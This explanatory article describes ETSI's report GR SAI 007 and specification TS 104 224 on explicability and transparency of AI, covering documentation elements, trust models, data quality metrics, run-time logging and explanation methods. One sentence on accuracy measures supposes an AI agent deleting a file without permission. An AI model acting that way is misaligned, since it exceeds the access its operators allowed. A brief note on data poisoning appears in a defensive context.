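# ETSI GR SAI 007: explicability and transparency of AI processing

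## What the report is and what it means by explicability and transparency

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing*, numbered GR SAI 007, is an 18-page report on how designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can assure other people that those systems are open to inspection and that someone can account for what they do. A security group at ETSI, a European standards body, published it in March 2023. Its successor, TS 104 224, followed in March 2025. It keeps the title and most of the text, and adds binding wording. In both documents, ETSI asks designers for a written account of the system that a lay person can follow, which it calls static explicability, and for evidence gathered while the system runs, which it calls run-time explicability.

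### ETSI and its kinds of document

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is an independent non-profit organisation based in Sophia Antipolis, France. It publishes more than 2,500 standards a year, all free to download, and played a leading part in developing the GSM and 5G mobile systems. ETSI, CEN and CENELEC are the three bodies that the European Commission recognises as writers of European standards.

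The letters before an ETSI document's number indicate its type and how much authority it has. ETSI's *Understanding standards* describes the types. A group report (GR) contains only informative material, meaning explanation and advice, and a single industry specification group approves it. The 2023 report therefore has a disclaimer on its cover stating that the text represents the views of the members who took part in that group, and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. A technical specification (TS) contains requirements, and ETSI chooses this type when it wants them available quickly. The technical committee that drafted the specification approves it, without a vote of the full membership.

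A harmonised standard, by contrast, has legal effect. One of the three European standards bodies writes it at the Commission's request, and once the EU's Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it is presumed to conform with the law in question. ETSI (2025), in a report comparing its work programme with the EU's AI Act, notes that a standards body cannot decide on its own to publish one. Neither document on explicability is a harmonised standard.

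The 2025 specification sets requirements only in a limited sense. ETSI repeats the World Trade Organisation's definition of a standard as something with which "compliance is not mandatory". The word "shall" binds a supplier who claims to conform to the specification, or whose customer has written it into a contract, while "should" marks a recommendation. The difference between the two documents shows in their front matter, where each lists verbs with a defined meaning. The 2025 list begins with "shall", which the 2023 report's list omits.

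### From report to specification

The industry group Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) published its report on 7 March 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* entry. On 17 October, ETSI (2023) announced that the group would become a technical committee because ETSI's rules bar industry groups from work that a Commission standardisation request covers. ETSI had the future AI Act and other laws in mind, but the Commission eventually addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC. The committee first met on 4 December, elected Scott Cadzow as chair and took over the group's work programme, as ETSI (2023) reported three days later.

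According to ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023*, the committee planned to republish the text in 2024 as a committee report. It instead came out in March 2025 as a specification with requirements. ETSI's catalogue describes the 2023 project as being about AI platforms able to "give assurance of" explainability and transparency, and the 2025 project as being about platforms able to "give support to claims of" them. The scope clause of the 2025 specification still refers to giving assurance, so the catalogue's seemingly weaker wording is not strong evidence that the project's aim changed.

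The 2025 specification supersedes the report for practical purposes and is now the document to work from, though ETSI's foreword uses the words "updates and extends" rather than "supersedes". GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue page, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing*, still listed the 2023 report as active in June 2026, which could mislead someone who finds it first.

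No later version appears to exist as of December 2026. In May 2026 iTeh's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC* catalogue offered only the 23-page edition of March 2025, and in July the ETSI *TC SAI* page listed no revision among the committee's newest documents. The report and the specification are both labelled "V1.1.1", because version numbering restarted when the specification got a new document number, so a citation also needs the document number or the year.

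The table below lists what changed in kind. "Normative" is the standards writers' term for the parts that count towards conformance.

| | 2023 report | 2025 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the main text | Advice only | Requirements, alongside advice that remains |
| Annex A, on trust | Informative | Normative, with a set of questions added |
| Templates for the documentation | None | Three, in an informative annex |
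| Definition of explainability | None | Taken from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 |

### The two definitions

ETSI's definitions are the same in both documents. Explicability is the "property of an action to be able to be accounted for or understood". Transparency is the "property of an action to be open to inspection with no hidden properties". ETSI explains explicability "in very crude terms" as being able to show how a system reached a result, or to "show your working", as a mathematics teacher would put it. Transparency adds the assurance that the working shown is complete. A designer could achieve explicability without transparency by correctly explaining how a model scored a loan application but leaving out a separate filter that ran before it.

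"Transparency" needed a definition partly because computer scientists already use the word for nearly the opposite. They call a process transparent when it runs without the user noticing it, a meaning ETSI sets aside. ETSI also makes an exception to "no hidden properties". According to a note in both documents, the duty to be transparent and explicable is not meant to disturb the mechanisms that protect intellectual property. ETSI gives no rule for how much may stay hidden under that note, and a supplier and an inspector could easily disagree about it.

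ETSI chose "explicability" mostly because of English usage. Most of the field writes "explainability", as ETSI did in its original description of the project. In the 2023 report, ETSI treats the two words as interchangeable but objects that "explainability" is not a commonly accepted word in UK English. By 2025 it had softened this objection, acknowledging that writers on AI do use the word, and its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) puts both in one heading, "Explainability (explicability)".

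The 2025 specification also includes the definition from ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, under which a system is explainable if it can express the "important factors influencing" its results in terms people can understand. ETSI treats "explicability" and "explainability" as synonyms, but its own definition differs slightly from ISO's because it is about whether anyone can account for an action, rather than which factors most influenced a system's results. A log of which component acted, on which data and for what purpose would provide much of the explicability ETSI describes. But it might not show which features of the data most influenced the decision, which ISO's definition requires and researchers in explainable AI (XAI) usually try to find out. Anyone checking a claim of "explainability" against the 2025 specification therefore needs to know which definition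 the supplier is using.

ETSI is more specific about what an account has to cover. It names three characteristics of intelligence and expects designers to describe each one that their system has:

- reasoning, the use of learned strategies to solve problems and make judgements under uncertainty;
- learning, the way the system's reasoning and other behaviour change in response to new input;
- communicating in natural language with people, particularly when the system cannot process its data to a known state.

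The account should make clear where in the system reasoning takes place and what data and algorithm it uses. ETSI's example of the benefit is a recruitment tool that filters candidates by some personal characteristic instead of by merit. ETSI argues that if the designers have to state the tool's purpose and justify their choice of data, the account will expose this filtering as the basis of the tool's reasoning. This is plausible where the designers chose the filter, as they did in the example. It is less clear that the same exercise would reveal an unintended bias that the model learned from its data, though ETSI's questions about data sources at least prompt designers to look for one.

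### Who the account is for

The 2023 report is intended for designers and implementers "who are making assurances to a lay person", according to its scope. ETSI left that wording out of the scope of the 2025 specification but still refers to the lay person in the main text. It describes this person in one place as having no knowledge of the specialised language of AI or of its programming techniques, and in another as someone who is not a professional programmer or system analyst. The first description is more demanding for a writer but safer to write for, since plenty of people who have never programmed for a living know some of the jargon.

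An explanation for a lay reader can include only a little technical detail. It aims to give a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and processing steps, which is much less than an engineer would need to reproduce the system or an auditor would need to test it.

### Why a security group took this up

ETSI says its security committee deals with explaining decisions to lay people because autonomous machines may make decisions that go against the people relying on them, either by design or through someone's malicious intent. People who cannot see how a decision was made are unlikely to notice either. ETSI therefore wants trust to be an attribute of a system that third parties can examine and verify, and in 2025 it added that nobody should attribute trust where the purpose is unclear.

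Of the purposes ETSI states for explicability, the one most closely linked to security is preventing an AI component from denying that it took part in an action or that it received the output of an action elsewhere in the system. Software does not deny things in the ordinary sense, so this presumably means that a system should hold enough evidence to tie each component to what it did, so that no supplier or operator can plausibly attribute the action to something else.

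The evidence described in ETSI GR SAI 007 resembles the evidence used for non-repudiation, a service that stops a party from credibly denying that it sent, received or did something. A digital signature on a purchase order is one example. The report calls its own intent "subtly different" because the evidence is meant to explain actions rather than to settle disputes. If a car's adaptive cruise control brakes hard on an empty road, non-repudiation requires only proof that the AI component issued the command and that the radar supplied the data. An engineer who wants an explanation would use the same records to work out the purpose of the braking and whether it was a valid action given the data at that moment.

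The distinction is smaller than ETSI suggests. ETSI wants the running system to produce "irrefutable" evidence and the documentation to name a liable party for each element, and both are most useful to people who already disagree about what happened.

### Annex A: trust, and why nobody can yet add it up

Annex A is about how a person or organisation comes to trust an AI system. ETSI starts from an entity A deciding whether to trust an entity B. The decision depends on who or what B is, and on the contexts to which A limits the trust. ETSI then describes three common models. A hospital (A) considering a diagnostic system (B) can illustrate them:

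- *Delegated trust.* The hospital cannot judge the system, so it leaves the decision to a testing body (C).
- *Collaborative trust.* The hospital and the testing body work out together whether to trust the system.
- *Transitive trust.* The hospital trusts the system because the testing body already does.

ETSI refers readers to its guidance on virtualised networks, *Network Functions Virtualisation (NFV); NFV Security; Security and Trust Guidance*, for a fuller treatment. The current version dates from December 2024.

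An AI system complicates these models because it has no single root of trust, that is, no one component on which confidence in everything else can rest. The relying party has to trust the learning process, the data sources and the actions the system takes. ETSI calls each such relationship a trust association and gives each its own trust value, assessed independently. The trust value of the whole system is then the sum of the parts:

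V(system) = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ

where V₁ to Vₙ are the values of the system's n trust associations. ETSI describes this as a "(vector) sum", so each value may have several components.

Nobody can currently calculate this sum, because ETSI left the metrics for the trust values "for further study" in both 2023 and 2025. It suggests only that trust can be associated with accuracy or other measures of the processing. It gives no scale and no list of the vector's components, so a supplier who quotes a trust value "according to TS 104 224" has devised that number itself.

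The formula would need more work even with a scale. If the values were ordinary positive numbers, a system with five associations at 0.6 each would score 3.0, higher than the 2.7 for a system with three at 0.9 each, only because it has more associations. A high value for one association could also offset a dangerously low value for another, although an attacker needs only one weak point. Using separate vector components for different kinds of trust might avoid some of these problems, but that depends on how ETSI defines the components, which it has not yet done.

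The 2023 report and the 2025 specification both recommend assuming a zero-trust model, in which no user, device or application is trusted by default and each must pass verification. The 2023 report gives no method for this verification, but the 2025 specification adds one called ZT-Kipling, which is more usable than the formula. Its name recalls Rudyard Kipling's verse about six question words. Designers repeat its five steps as needed: define what needs protection, map the traffic to and from it, design a zero-trust architecture around it, write the security policy, then monitor and maintain the result. At each step they ask the same six questions about the system's assets and about whatever seeks access to them.

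| Question | About an asset | About access to it |
|---|---|---|
| What | What is it? | What kind of entity wants access? |
| Why | Why does the system contain it? | Why does the entity need it? |
| When | Is it permanent or temporary, and what invokes it? | Is this a reasonable time for access? |
| How | What does it need in order to operate? | How does the asset verify permission? |
| Where | Where is it, logically and geographically? | Is the entity local or remote? |
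| Who | Who owns it? | Who is the entity? |

A designer can answer these questions today for a training data set or a deployed model without using a metric. Because the questions come from access control, none of the twelve covers whether a model learned the right thing, although ETSI lists the learning process among the things a relying party must trust. Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, presented the same six questions at a workshop in May 2025 as a way to reinforce conventional security, and warned that verifying integrity will be harder for AI because the data is always changing.

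Annex A is normative, but it requires little of a supplier. Its provisions on building a trust model and applying the questions all use "should", and the only "shall" is in the first step, where designers identify what "shall be protected". An assessor who found that a supplier had ignored the six questions could record only a departure from a recommendation. The March 2025 specification cites the method as a technical report, TR 104 102, but ETSI published it six months later as a technical specification, TS 104 102, *Cyber Security (CYBER); Encrypted Traffic Integration (ETI); ZT-Kipling methodology* (2025).

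## Writing the static account of a system and its data

ETSI's static account has five documentation elements. The 2023 report and the 2025 specification describe them in the same words, but only the 2025 text has a column showing which are mandatory.

| Element | What the supplier writes | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Statement of system purpose | What the system is for and what part AI plays in it, so that a lay person can follow | Mandatory |
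| 2a Identification of data sources | Where the data comes from and how the supplier verifies that the source is authentic | Mandatory |
| 2b Purpose of data sources | What each source does for the system | Mandatory |
| 2c Methods used to determine data quality | How the supplier checks that the data is fair and accurate, and finds and corrects bias | Strongly recommended |
| 3 Identity of liable party | Who corrects errors in each data or processing element, or maintains it | Mandatory |

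It is slightly unclear whether 2c is required. Just above the table, ETSI writes that the components in it, which include 2c, "shall be clearly identifiable" in the documentation. But ETSI would have had no reason to mark 2c differently if it meant to require it, so an assessor should probably go by the column. A supplier could then leave 2c empty and still claim to conform.

The account also needs to be updated when the system changes. ETSI gives the example of a garden camera that learns from pictures to recognise cats, dogs, foxes and badgers. A lay person who has read the account can test the camera by getting a dog to walk past it. If the designers later add gait analysis, because dogs and cats move differently, they need to add it to the account. In 2023 ETSI recommended such updates but did not require them.

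### The statement of purpose

The statement should be in natural language and make explicit the role of AI, which can have several parts. For a voice assistant, ETSI lists separate AI functions for recognising speech, parsing it into commands, speaking replies and putting search results into sentences, although the user may perceive a single AI.

In 2025 ETSI added four characteristics that an assessor has to be able to find in the statement:

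- *Unambiguous:* nobody can interpret the purpose in more than one way.
- *Complete:* the reader needs no other document to understand it.
- *Precise:* the wording is exact and leaves out detail that might confuse.
- *Well-structured:* the parts are in a suitable order and easy to read.

ETSI's own example, adaptive cruise control, dates from 2023, before these tests existed. The driver sets a target speed, but keeping strictly to it can be unsafe. The AI therefore brakes and accelerates as needed to keep a safe distance from other vehicles while spending as much time as possible at the target speed, which it never exceeds. It uses data from the car's sensors and the driver.

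The statement is well structured, moving from the purpose to the role of the AI and then to the method and the data. It is also fairly precise, and leaves the position of the radar to the entry on data sources. But it is ambiguous, because ETSI puts "safe" in quotation marks and never says what distance counts as safe. One reader may picture a fixed distance and another a gap that grows with speed. The statement is also incomplete, because the reader has to look elsewhere for the rule. A designer could fix both problems by adding a sentence such as "The system stays at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, even if this means driving below the target speed."

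Almost all prose can be misread, so an assessor needs a practical substitute for the first test. One option is to give the statement to a few lay readers and compare what they think the system does.

### Six questions about the data

For the data elements, ETSI recommends that the liable party document answers to six questions:

1. Where does the data come from?
2. How does the supplier verify that the source is authentic?
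3. What role does the source play in the system?
4. How does the supplier determine whether the data fairly and accurately represents the input it wants?
5. What has the supplier done to find out whether the data is biased?
6. What has it done to compensate for any bias?

Some answers are short. For the cruise control, the answer to question 1 is that the distance data comes from radar at the front left, centre and right of the vehicle.

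The questions on bias take more work to answer. ETSI concedes that all data is arguably biased and that every designer selects data, so it asks designers to document their sources as objectively as possible. If similar sources were available, the designer may have to show why they chose one over the others. ETSI gives two example reasons, cost and trust in the source, which it distinguishes from trust in the source's content. Lower cost is a legitimate reason, and knowing about it helps an inspector decide where to look more closely. To compensate for bias, a designer can change how the system ranks the data or modify the source directly, and should record either step in plain language.

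Questions 1 and 2 supply element 2a, and question 3 supplies 2b. The other three belong to 2c, so everything about bias is in the only element that is not mandatory. This is consistent with the original plan. The AI Standards Hub entry for the 2023 report lists allowing independent determination of bias as one aim, with "a light touch" in brackets.

### Data transparency

The six answers are the supplier's own description of its data. Data transparency is the recipient's ability to check the data. The recipient should be able to tell whether a third party has altered it since the sender released it. ETSI suggests using cryptographic hashes for this. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

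In 2025 ETSI extended this check to three phases. It requires "mathematical integrity" for data in transit between systems and data at rest in storage. Computation is meant to change data in process, so for that phase ETSI recommends assuring the integrity of the processing instead.

A hash can show that a file has not changed since the sender computed the hash, but not that the contents were right at that point.

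The recipient also needs to know where the data came from. ETSI requires at least one of these measures:

- The recipient can identify the source.
- The recipient can verify who is liable for the source.
- The recipient can verify that the source has authority to share the data. This is meant to limit the use of unlawfully obtained data, such as material that infringes copyright.

In 2023 ETSI said only that such measures "may" be needed. Its list that year included the identity of the source, which was replaced in the 2025 list by the identity of the liable entity.

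The requirement for "at least one" measure is easy to meet. Element 2a already obliges the supplier to identify its sources, so a supplier that has completed it has arguably done enough without checking anyone's authority to share. The template in Annex D is stricter, with a row for each measure, but it is only informative.

The template also has "consent to use" where the clause has "authority to share". An employer might have authority to share its files even if the people in them haven't consented to this use, so a careful supplier records both. The template has no row for integrity, although the clause is strictest about integrity.

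### A worked example: ranking job applicants

The recruitment tool in ETSI's example is biased by design, but a tool that gets its bias from the data is a harder case. Suppose a supplier sells a retail chain a tool, trained on the chain's past decisions, that ranks applicants for store manager jobs. The tool and its figures are invented. The table shows a bad and a good entry for purpose and for data source.

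| Element | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Purpose | "An advanced AI platform that finds the best candidates quickly and fairly." | "The system helps the chain's recruiters decide which applications to read first. AI does one job. It scores each application from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles those that recruiters chose for interview from 2021 to 2024. The system lists the highest scores first. It rejects nobody. A recruiter reads every application and decides whom to interview." |
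| 2a Data sources | "Historical HR data from the client." | "Source A: 12,400 applications for store manager jobs from 2021 to 2024, with the recruiter's decision on each. The chain exported and signed the file, and we checked the signature. Source B: the form that each new applicant completes on the chain's careers website. We check the website's certificate before accepting a form." |

The bad purpose entry fails the first test because "best" could mean the most qualified, the most likely to stay or the most like existing managers. It also omits what the AI does. The good entry makes clear to a lay reader that the score measures resemblance to people recruiters liked in the past, not ability to run a shop, even though the supplier might prefer not to advertise this. An inspector can't tell from the bad data entry which years, jobs or decisions the tool was trained on.

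The rest of the static template could read:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2b Purpose of sources | "Source A trains the scoring model (10,400 applications) and tests it (2,000). Source B supplies the applications that the system ranks." |
| 2c Data quality methods | "In Source A, recruiters invited 30% of men and 18% of women to interview. We removed names and sex from the training data and gave more weight to women whom recruiters had invited. In the test, 27% of men and 22% of women reached the top quarter of the ranking. We have not tested for age or ethnicity. Performance ratings of current managers would be a better guide to ability, but only 310 managers have them." |
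| 3 Liable party | "Errors in Sources A and B: the chain's head of recruitment data. Errors in the scores, and maintenance of the model: our product manager. Names and contact details attached." |

The data transparency template begins with two rows for attaching the static and run-time statements. The other rows apply to each data source separately. This report adds the last row below because the template has no row on integrity.

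| Row | Source A: past applications | Source B: new applications |
|---|---|---|
| T-3a Source | The chain's recruitment database. The signature matches the chain's key. | The chain's careers website. The certificate is valid. |
| T-3b Liability | Contract in which the chain accepts responsibility for the accuracy of the export. | The same contract covers faults in collecting and sending the forms. |
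| T-3c Consent | The chain's written authority to share, and the consent wording it has used since 2021. We excluded older applications, whose wording did not cover this use. | The chain's written authority to share, and the consent that each applicant gives before submitting the form. |
| Integrity | We compare the file's hash on receipt and before each training run. | We verify each form on arrival and store it with a hash. |

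### What a correct account leaves unsettled

Suppose a woman complains that the tool ranked her too low. The account lists the chain as responsible for errors in Source A and the supplier as responsible for errors in the scores. But Source A may contain no error in the ordinary sense, because it accurately records what recruiters decided, and the model may have learned those decisions accurately too. The chain and the supplier can then each cite the entry that makes the other responsible.

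The liable party entry identifies whom the applicant should contact, but it does not determine who is legally liable, which depends on the contract and the applicable law. ETSI asks only that the entry be consistent with the supplier's other obligations when placing products on the market, and the notice at the front of the specification disclaims any assurance that the text conforms to any law. Naming an individual is even harder. ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025) points out that it is difficult to attribute an error to one person because many engineers and researchers work on any one system.

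A truthful account can also describe a discriminatory system. If the supplier had skipped the reweighting, it could have written "Recruiters invited 30% of men and 18% of women. We made no correction." The tool might well then carry the old preference into every new ranking. Where a designer has preselected data to achieve a particular result, ETSI expects the designer either to explain this as part of the system's purpose or to remove it by design, so an explanation is enough. The disclosure would still be useful evidence for a regulator or a rejected applicant, but 2c is not mandatory, so a supplier with something to hide could leave the figures out.

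### Measuring data quality

Annex C is meant to help with element 2c, but it is the least developed part of the specification. It lists six common measures of data quality: accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, uniqueness and validity. None directly measures bias. The column headed "Role in AI/ML" is blank for every measure except uniqueness, and validity has no definition. The table is the same as in 2023.

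In the one completed cell, ETSI usefully warns that removing duplicates can make a statistical analysis misleading, because repeated values may be genuine. In the job example, one person's applications for two vacancies may look like duplicates but record two separate decisions.

In the annex, ETSI also cautions about poisoning, in which an attacker plants data to corrupt what a model learns. Its earlier guidance suggested looking for values far outside the norm. ETSI notes that people can influence opinion by emphasizing data differently, without changing much of it, and that a filter for unusual values may also catch real variation.

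A different ETSI committee has since done much of the missing work. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics, nearly all with a formula and a small example. They include every measure in Annex C except validity, and add others for label quality, bias, anonymity and confidentiality. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements.

The metric most relevant to the job example is representation bias, which ETSI measures with the disparate impact ratio:

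ratio = (rate of favourable outcomes in the protected group) ÷ (rate in the reference group)

ETSI notes that people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible bias. Its example, also a tool that screens job applicants, selects 80 of 100 people from the reference group for interview and 56 of 100 from the protected group, so the ratio is 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70. For the invented store manager tool, the ratio is 0.60 in the past decisions (18 ÷ 30) and about 0.81 in the test ranking (22 ÷ 27). The second figure is just above 0.8 and does not cover age or ethnicity.

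ETSI tried out the metrics on two public datasets. One contains data on people from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The main results for its 32,561 training records were:

| Metric | What ETSI checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of cells that contain a value | 99.1% |
| Uniqueness | Share of records left after discounting exact copies | 99.93% |
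| Coverage | How many of five racial categories appear | 100% |
| Representation bias | Share of women with high incomes, divided by the share of men | 0.36 |
| Anonymity | Smallest group with the same age, race, sex and country | 1 person |
| Confidentiality | Share of sensitive records with masking or encryption | 0% |

Full coverage means only that each racial category appears at least once, so a dataset with a single Black person could score 100%. The ratio of 0.36 is a warning about what a model might learn from the data. It does not show that the data is wrong, since an accurate record of unequal incomes would give the same figure. The anonymity result means that someone who knew those four facts about the most exposed person could pick out that person's record. Other people in the dataset may be harder to find.

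The other dataset, from a NASA simulation of 100 aircraft engines, got nearly perfect marks. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, called it sensor readings from aircraft engines, but ETSI itself describes the perfect integrity score as characteristic of good synthetic data. The accuracy score of 100% came from 192 readings of one temperature sensor on one engine, all within three standard deviations of their average. This check rules out extreme values, but a sensor that always read five degrees too high would also have passed.

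ETSI acknowledges that many of the metrics need outside information, and that measuring the accuracy of data about people usually requires something to check it against, such as tax records for income. It recommends turning the definitions into a specification and developing standard test methods. For now, a supplier can use the formulas to put figures in element 2c, as long as it states what it compared and where it set the threshold. It could also use BSI's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning*, a published standard with quality measures and guidance on reporting them.

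A free tool is also available and, according to ETSI, can score any dataset on all 18 metrics. Sejong University's *Validating dataset using Data Quality Metrics and defined formular*, the proposal for the tool, defined success as calculating at least three metrics on test data designed for the purpose.

### Reusing model cards and datasheets

Many suppliers will already have some of this material in another format. Researchers at Google introduced the model card, an information sheet on a trained model's intended uses and performance. A datasheet for datasets is a questionnaire about why and how someone created a dataset, what it contains and who maintains it. ETSI says that model cards perform "much of the above role" and that datasheets are consistent with its intentions.

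Datasheets and model cards each cover a different part of the static account. ETSI compared both formats with the information that the AI Act calls for, counting partial coverage as coverage. Datasheets covered six of the seven items about data and none of the twelve about the AI system. Model cards covered four of the data items and five of the system items. A datasheet can therefore supply most of elements 2a to 2c, though ETSI warns that keeping one current takes a lot of work for a large or changing dataset. A model card is a good starting point for element 1, but it describes a model, so the supplier still has to explain what the whole system does with the model's output.

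Element 3, the liable party, will probably need the most new writing. *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Jankovic, 2026) includes a sample model card for a healthcare system with one heading for "Contact & Governance", but element 3 calls for someone to be accountable for each data source and processing step.

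## Recording and explaining what the running system does

The static account describes a system as its designers built it. Finding out what the system did at a particular time takes evidence from that time, which ETSI wants the system itself to supply. Run-time explicability (RTE) is a service in the running system that collects, keeps, makes available and validates "irrefutable evidence" about the purpose of an action and the data that contributed to it. People can then judge whether the action was valid at the time.

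The service depends on the static account, because a log entry that mentions "Source A" is of little use to anyone who cannot look up what Source A is and who is responsible for it. Unlike the static account, ETSI intends run-time evidence more for the developer and others in the supply chain than for the lay person.

ETSI adds two questions to the six about data:

1. What happens to data between acquisition and curation, the stage at which the designer prepares it for the model?
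2. Which metrics determine changes in what the system learns or how it weights data?

For the invented job-applicant tool, the answer to question 1 would include the fact that the supplier removed names and sex from the past applications. Question 2 is about learning, and ETSI wants the user to know what the learning involves even if the designer keeps the intellectual property in it secret. The supplier could write that it retrains the model each January and deploys the new version only if the gap between men and women in the top quarter of the ranking has not grown. Despite the name "run-time", both questions also cover how the model is built, trained and tested. Each has a row in the run-time template, but ETSI does not require answers.

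### Choosing what to log

An AI system can make decisions so fast that keeping a detailed, secure record of each one could overload it. ETSI made this point in 2023 and concluded that designers should make the rationale for a decision clear instead of recording everything. In 2025 ETSI kept the argument and added two requirements. The documentation has to identify which events the system logs, and each record has to contain enough to identify what triggered the event. ETSI also recommends that the record include:

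- the time, and the clock or reference point behind it;
- the versions of the software involved or affected;
- the hardware involved or affected;
- the data involved or affected, and its supply chain.

It should also be clear who is liable for resolving the event's impact.

The overload argument is much stronger for adaptive cruise control, which may adjust a car's speed many times a second, than for the job-applicant tool, which would handle about 3,100 applications a year based on the past figures. The tool's supplier could easily log every application. But ETSI lets suppliers choose which events to log, so a supplier that logged only software crashes, and documented this, would arguably meet the first requirement.

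A record for one application might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and trigger | Scoring of application 20871, which started automatically when the form arrived |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:27 UTC, by the server's clock |
| Software | Form reader 3.1, scoring model 2.4, ranking module 1.9 |
| Hardware | Supplier's server 7 |
| Data in | The applicant's form from Source B, with a valid website certificate and a matching hash |
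| Data behind the model | Source A, in the version exported on 3 February 2025 |
| Data out | Score of 41, position 212 of 260 |
| Liable party | Form: the chain's head of recruitment data. Score: the supplier's product manager |

An investigator could use this record to establish which model scored the application, on what data and with what result. An applicant could not use it to find out why she scored 41, because the record would look the same whether the model had marked her down for too little experience or for a career break. An engineer could confirm the score by running model 2.4 on the form again. To find out whether the career break mattered, the engineer could run the model on a copy of the form without the break and see whether the score jumped. Both tests are possible only if the supplier has kept the old model, which ETSI does not ask for.

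ETSI's list also has no field for the rationale, although ETSI asks for a clear rationale in exchange for less logging. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is enough to support the decision whether or not it played any part in it (ISO/IEC, 2025). "Less than two years in retail" might justify a score of 41 even if the model had responded to the career break. ETSI does not define "rationale", so an assessor should check which of the two a supplier is offering.

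### Making the evidence irrefutable

Neither the 2023 report nor the 2025 specification explains how to make the evidence irrefutable. ETSI gives no rules for signing log records, who may delete them or how long to keep them. Its requirement of "mathematical integrity" for stored data could arguably cover a log, but that requirement is in the clause on data transparency, which is about data that one party receives from another. A hash stored beside the log would also do little to protect it from its owner, who could edit a record and compute a new hash.

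A supplier could do better by signing each record and including in it the hash of the previous one, so that a later deletion breaks the chain. It could also send the latest hash to an outside party every day. These steps would make it very hard to change old records unnoticed, but they would not correct a record that was wrong when the software logged it, such as one with the wrong model version.

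CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard of May 2026, fills some of the gap. The draft, which may still change, has clauses on storage, retention and log protection. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. CEN also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, for example when an application never receives a score. A supplier working only from ETSI's list could easily miss that case.

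### Precision and recall

In 2023 ETSI advised that the designer should be able to define how accurate the system is. The 2025 specification requires the designer to define and publish the expected accuracy, including the measure and the level to be met, though ETSI sets no minimum. It recommends two measures:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

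Precision is the share of the system's positive decisions that are correct. Recall is the share of actual positive cases that the system finds. In ETSI's first example, an image contains twelve dogs and ten cats. The system labels eight animals as dogs, but three of them are cats. It therefore has five true positives, three false positives and seven false negatives (the dogs it missed). Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%.

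The second example is a secure building with face recognition at the door. The system recognises 150 people and admits 100, of whom 98 have a right to enter, so its precision is 98%. A total of 120 of the 150 people have that right, so its recall is 98/120, or about 82%, and it fails to admit 22 people who should get in.

Neither figure tells the building's owner how likely an intruder is to get in. If the 150 people are everyone who came to the door, 30 of them had no right to enter and the system admitted 2:

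false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) = 2 ÷ 30 ≈ 6.7%

The door system had 98% precision, yet it admitted 2 of the 30 people who were not entitled to enter. Its precision was high largely because most visitors were entitled to enter. If 300 unentitled people had come and the system had admitted them at the same rate, 20 would have got in, and precision would have fallen to 98/118, or 83%, without any change to the system.

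ETSI recommends reporting precision and recall for both static and live data, but notes that they are reliable only when the right answers are known. For live data, someone has to work out those answers, perhaps by checking a sample by hand. This is even harder for the job-applicant tool, because there is no agreed list of applicants who deserved an interview. If the supplier used the recruiters' past choices as the right answers, the tool would score well for copying their preference for men.

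To use either formula, someone must be able to mark each output as right or wrong and count the cases the system should have found. That suits a classifier, which sorts things into categories. But a system that summarises contracts can produce many acceptable summaries, and an invented clause may do more damage than several clumsy sentences. An agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, may complete the task but delete a file without permission. ETSI allows other measures as long as the documentation identifies them. For example, an agent's supplier could publish the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of runs in which it does something unauthorised.

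### Methods from explainable AI

Accuracy figures also don't show why a system gets its answers right. XAI researchers develop methods to explain this, which ETSI presents as an optional complement to documentation and logs. Some methods give global explanations of how a model generally reaches its predictions, for instance by listing the features that matter most, while others give local explanations of a single prediction. A regulator checking the job-applicant tool for bias would probably start with a global explanation, while a rejected applicant would want a local one.

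For structured data, such as the answers on a form, ETSI calls probabilistic methods promising. For images it suggests layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, explain as a way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a neural network gives a picture a score of 10 for "scooter". LRP starts with that 10 and works backwards through the network's layers. At each layer it divides a neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. One version uses this rule:

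Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ ÷ Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺ ] Rⱼ

Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i, xᵢ is its activation, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the strength of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, counted as zero if negative. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 10, they receive 7.5 and 2.5 of that relevance. The pixels' shares add up to the original score, and colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap.

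An older technique, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed. On the scooter picture it highlighted empty street, because something like a motorbike there would have raised the score, while LRP highlighted parts of the scooter. Samek and colleagues caution that no single version of the LRP rule suits every model.

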